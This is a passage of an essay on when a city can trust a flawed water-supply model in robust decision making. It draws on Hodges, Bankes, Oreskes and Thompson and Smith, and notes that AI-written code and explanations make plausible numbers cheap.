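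AI makes some of these checks much cheaper than others. An agent can do new runs of the model and write a second model for very little money, but it can't add real droughts to the historical record, and experienced hydrologists remain scarce. The cheapest checks mostly concern the claim about the model, so a city could easily buy many of them and still know almost nothing about whether the model fits the river. There is also no evidence that officials would notice an error just by reading the sentence, because experiments with users have relied on models that the researchers considered sound.

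### The case for using the model anyway

Hodges worked at RAND when analysts there were arguing about combat simulations, and he called them "bad models", a deliberately rude name. He meant models that data contradict, that are grossly implausible in some respect, or that nobody has data to test. He held that people could still use such a model legitimately if their reasoning did not require it to be true. He listed six uses: organising data, running an automatic system that people judge by its results, arguing from an extreme case, helping people think, illustrating an idea to help sell it, and training.

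Arguing from an extreme case is the most useful of these for the city. Hodges's example is JANUS, a combat simulation in which new weapons work as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. Real combat would be harder on the weapons, so the army can reject one that does badly in JANUS, but a good result there is no reason to buy it.

The city's faulty model also makes the plan look better than it is, because it includes water that does not exist. If the plan runs short even with the extra water, it will run short without it. An official who knows only the direction of the model's errors can therefore trust the failures inside the box, but not the passes outside it. If the model exaggerated leakage instead, the passes would be reliable and the failures would be in doubt.

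Hodges divides the extreme-case argument into three parts, all of which must hold. The preferred choice must follow if the model's assumptions are true, those assumptions must mark a limit on the real situation, and reality must differ from them in a direction that strengthens the conclusion. Evidence for the last two has to come largely from outside the model. Hodges warns that this becomes harder as models grow, because their structure becomes obscure and coding errors become more likely. This is a serious limitation for AI-written code, because someone has to show which way the model errs, and there may be no way to tell when the program is long and nobody has read it.

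A model can meet a lower standard when it is used to help people think. Hodges's rule is that a bad model "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". If the box leads the city to ask how it would cope with fast growth and drought together, the model has been useful even if the figure of 11 is meaningless. To show how little such a figure proves, Hodges imagined hiring his 15-year-old nephew to fill in the blanks on a set of briefing charts. The researchers would throw away any chart they could not explain. The remaining charts would have the same logical standing as charts from a combat model, because in both cases people accepted the numbers that came with a plausible story. Hodges conceded that the nephew, though far cheaper, would probably produce more unusable charts.

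AI changes this comparison because it can easily produce both the numbers and a plausible explanation for them. That is useful for generating questions, but it also means that a convincing explanation for the figure of 11 is hardly any evidence that the figure is correct.

Bankes thought the main product of an analysis should be an argument that people can inspect, and that the final version would often not mention a computer model. For the city, the argument might be that demand growing by 2 percent a year will be 49 percent higher after 20 years, while the city's right to river water is fixed. Its reservoir covers two dry years at present demand but would cover less than a year and a half at the higher level, so a long drought late in the plan would empty it. An official can check each step with a calculator and a copy of the water right, without relying on the model.

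The argument is simple, but the thousands of runs may still have helped people find it, because growth and drought were only one of many possible combinations. Some results cannot be reduced to a short argument, because the plan fails through a long chain of interactions. For those results, officials can rely only on the model's output and the partial checks.

### The case against

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because such systems are open. The inputs are incomplete, the measurements depend on further assumptions, and something outside the model can always intervene. The paper gives the example of a writer who promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains. If it rains and the writer is out, the promise may have been sincere but incomplete, because it did not allow for a relative's death. If the writer is home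 working, it may still be sunny. Similarly, agreement with observations can support a model to some degree but never prove it.

Not all modellers accept this. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists described validation as essential and others as impossible. Part of the disagreement is over what "validation" means. Hodges thinks the important question is whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and notes that the purpose may not require the model to match reality at all.

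Defenders of RDM can even claim Oreskes and colleagues as allies. The paper by Oreskes and colleagues ends by recommending that people use models to challenge existing ideas rather than confirm them, and an RDM analyst uses a model to find where a plan fails. This reply works for the failures inside the box, but not for the implied message that the plan is safe everywhere else. A mayor who reads the city's sentence and relaxes because growth is only 1 percent is using the model as confirmation, which the paper warns against.

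Thompson and Smith's broader complaint is about "model-land", an imaginary world in which people judge models against other models and nothing can happen that the models leave out. Sixty fresh runs and a comparison between two simulations both take place entirely in model-land. People who stay there do not consider a "Big Surprise", an event that matters greatly but that the model cannot represent. They find that such events happen disturbingly often.

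They add that in many complex systems, a small error in a model's equations eventually makes its forecasts wildly wrong, even from a perfect starting point. They call this the Hawkmoth Effect, after the better-known Butterfly Effect, which concerns small errors in the starting point.

Hodges cites RAND research on simple combat models in which one side withdraws once the ratio of forces passes a threshold. Tiny changes in some inputs could produce very different and counterintuitive outcomes. The city's water balance may not be this sensitive, since counting the wastewater twice only moved the danger level by 2 units. But the adaptive plans that RDM analysts like can also contain thresholds, such as a rule that imposes restrictions whenever a reservoir falls below a set level. Analysts should at least check whether the results of such plans change sharply with small changes in the inputs.

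Thompson and Smith describe two ways out of model-land that don't require people to abandon models. For weather-like tasks, people can keep testing predictions against events. For climate-like tasks, they need experts to judge how far the model is likely to differ from reality and to state that judgement alongside the result. Their example is the 2013 climate assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Climate models produced a range that held 90 percent of their results for global temperature in 2100. The panel's experts put the chance that the real temperature would fall in that range at only about two in three, on grounds that no number of extra model runs could have supplied.

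The city's engineers could add a similar judgement. Suppose they estimate a 10 percent chance of fast growth and low inflow together, and a 15 percent chance that the plan will fail because of something missing from the model, such as contamination, a lawsuit over water rights or a failed dam. The mayor would then know that the box describes the smaller part of the danger. Even if the engineers cannot know these probabilities or agree on them, as an RDM analyst may object, they could still say whether they think the unmodelled danger is larger or smaller than the modelled one. That is often enough to decide whether to keep some money in reserve.

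Sometimes the experts will have no basis even for that. Thompson and Smith advise humanitarian agencies on whether to release money ahead of a disaster. They found that forecasts of a heatwave in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, early enough to help vulnerable people. For some other hazards, they expect forecasts to contain almost no useful information, and they plan to tell the agencies to decide on other grounds. They think it makes no sense to use a misleading forecast just because it is the best available. A city in that position should leave the figure of 11 out of the briefing and give the mayor the argument about growth, the fixed water right and the two-year reservoir.
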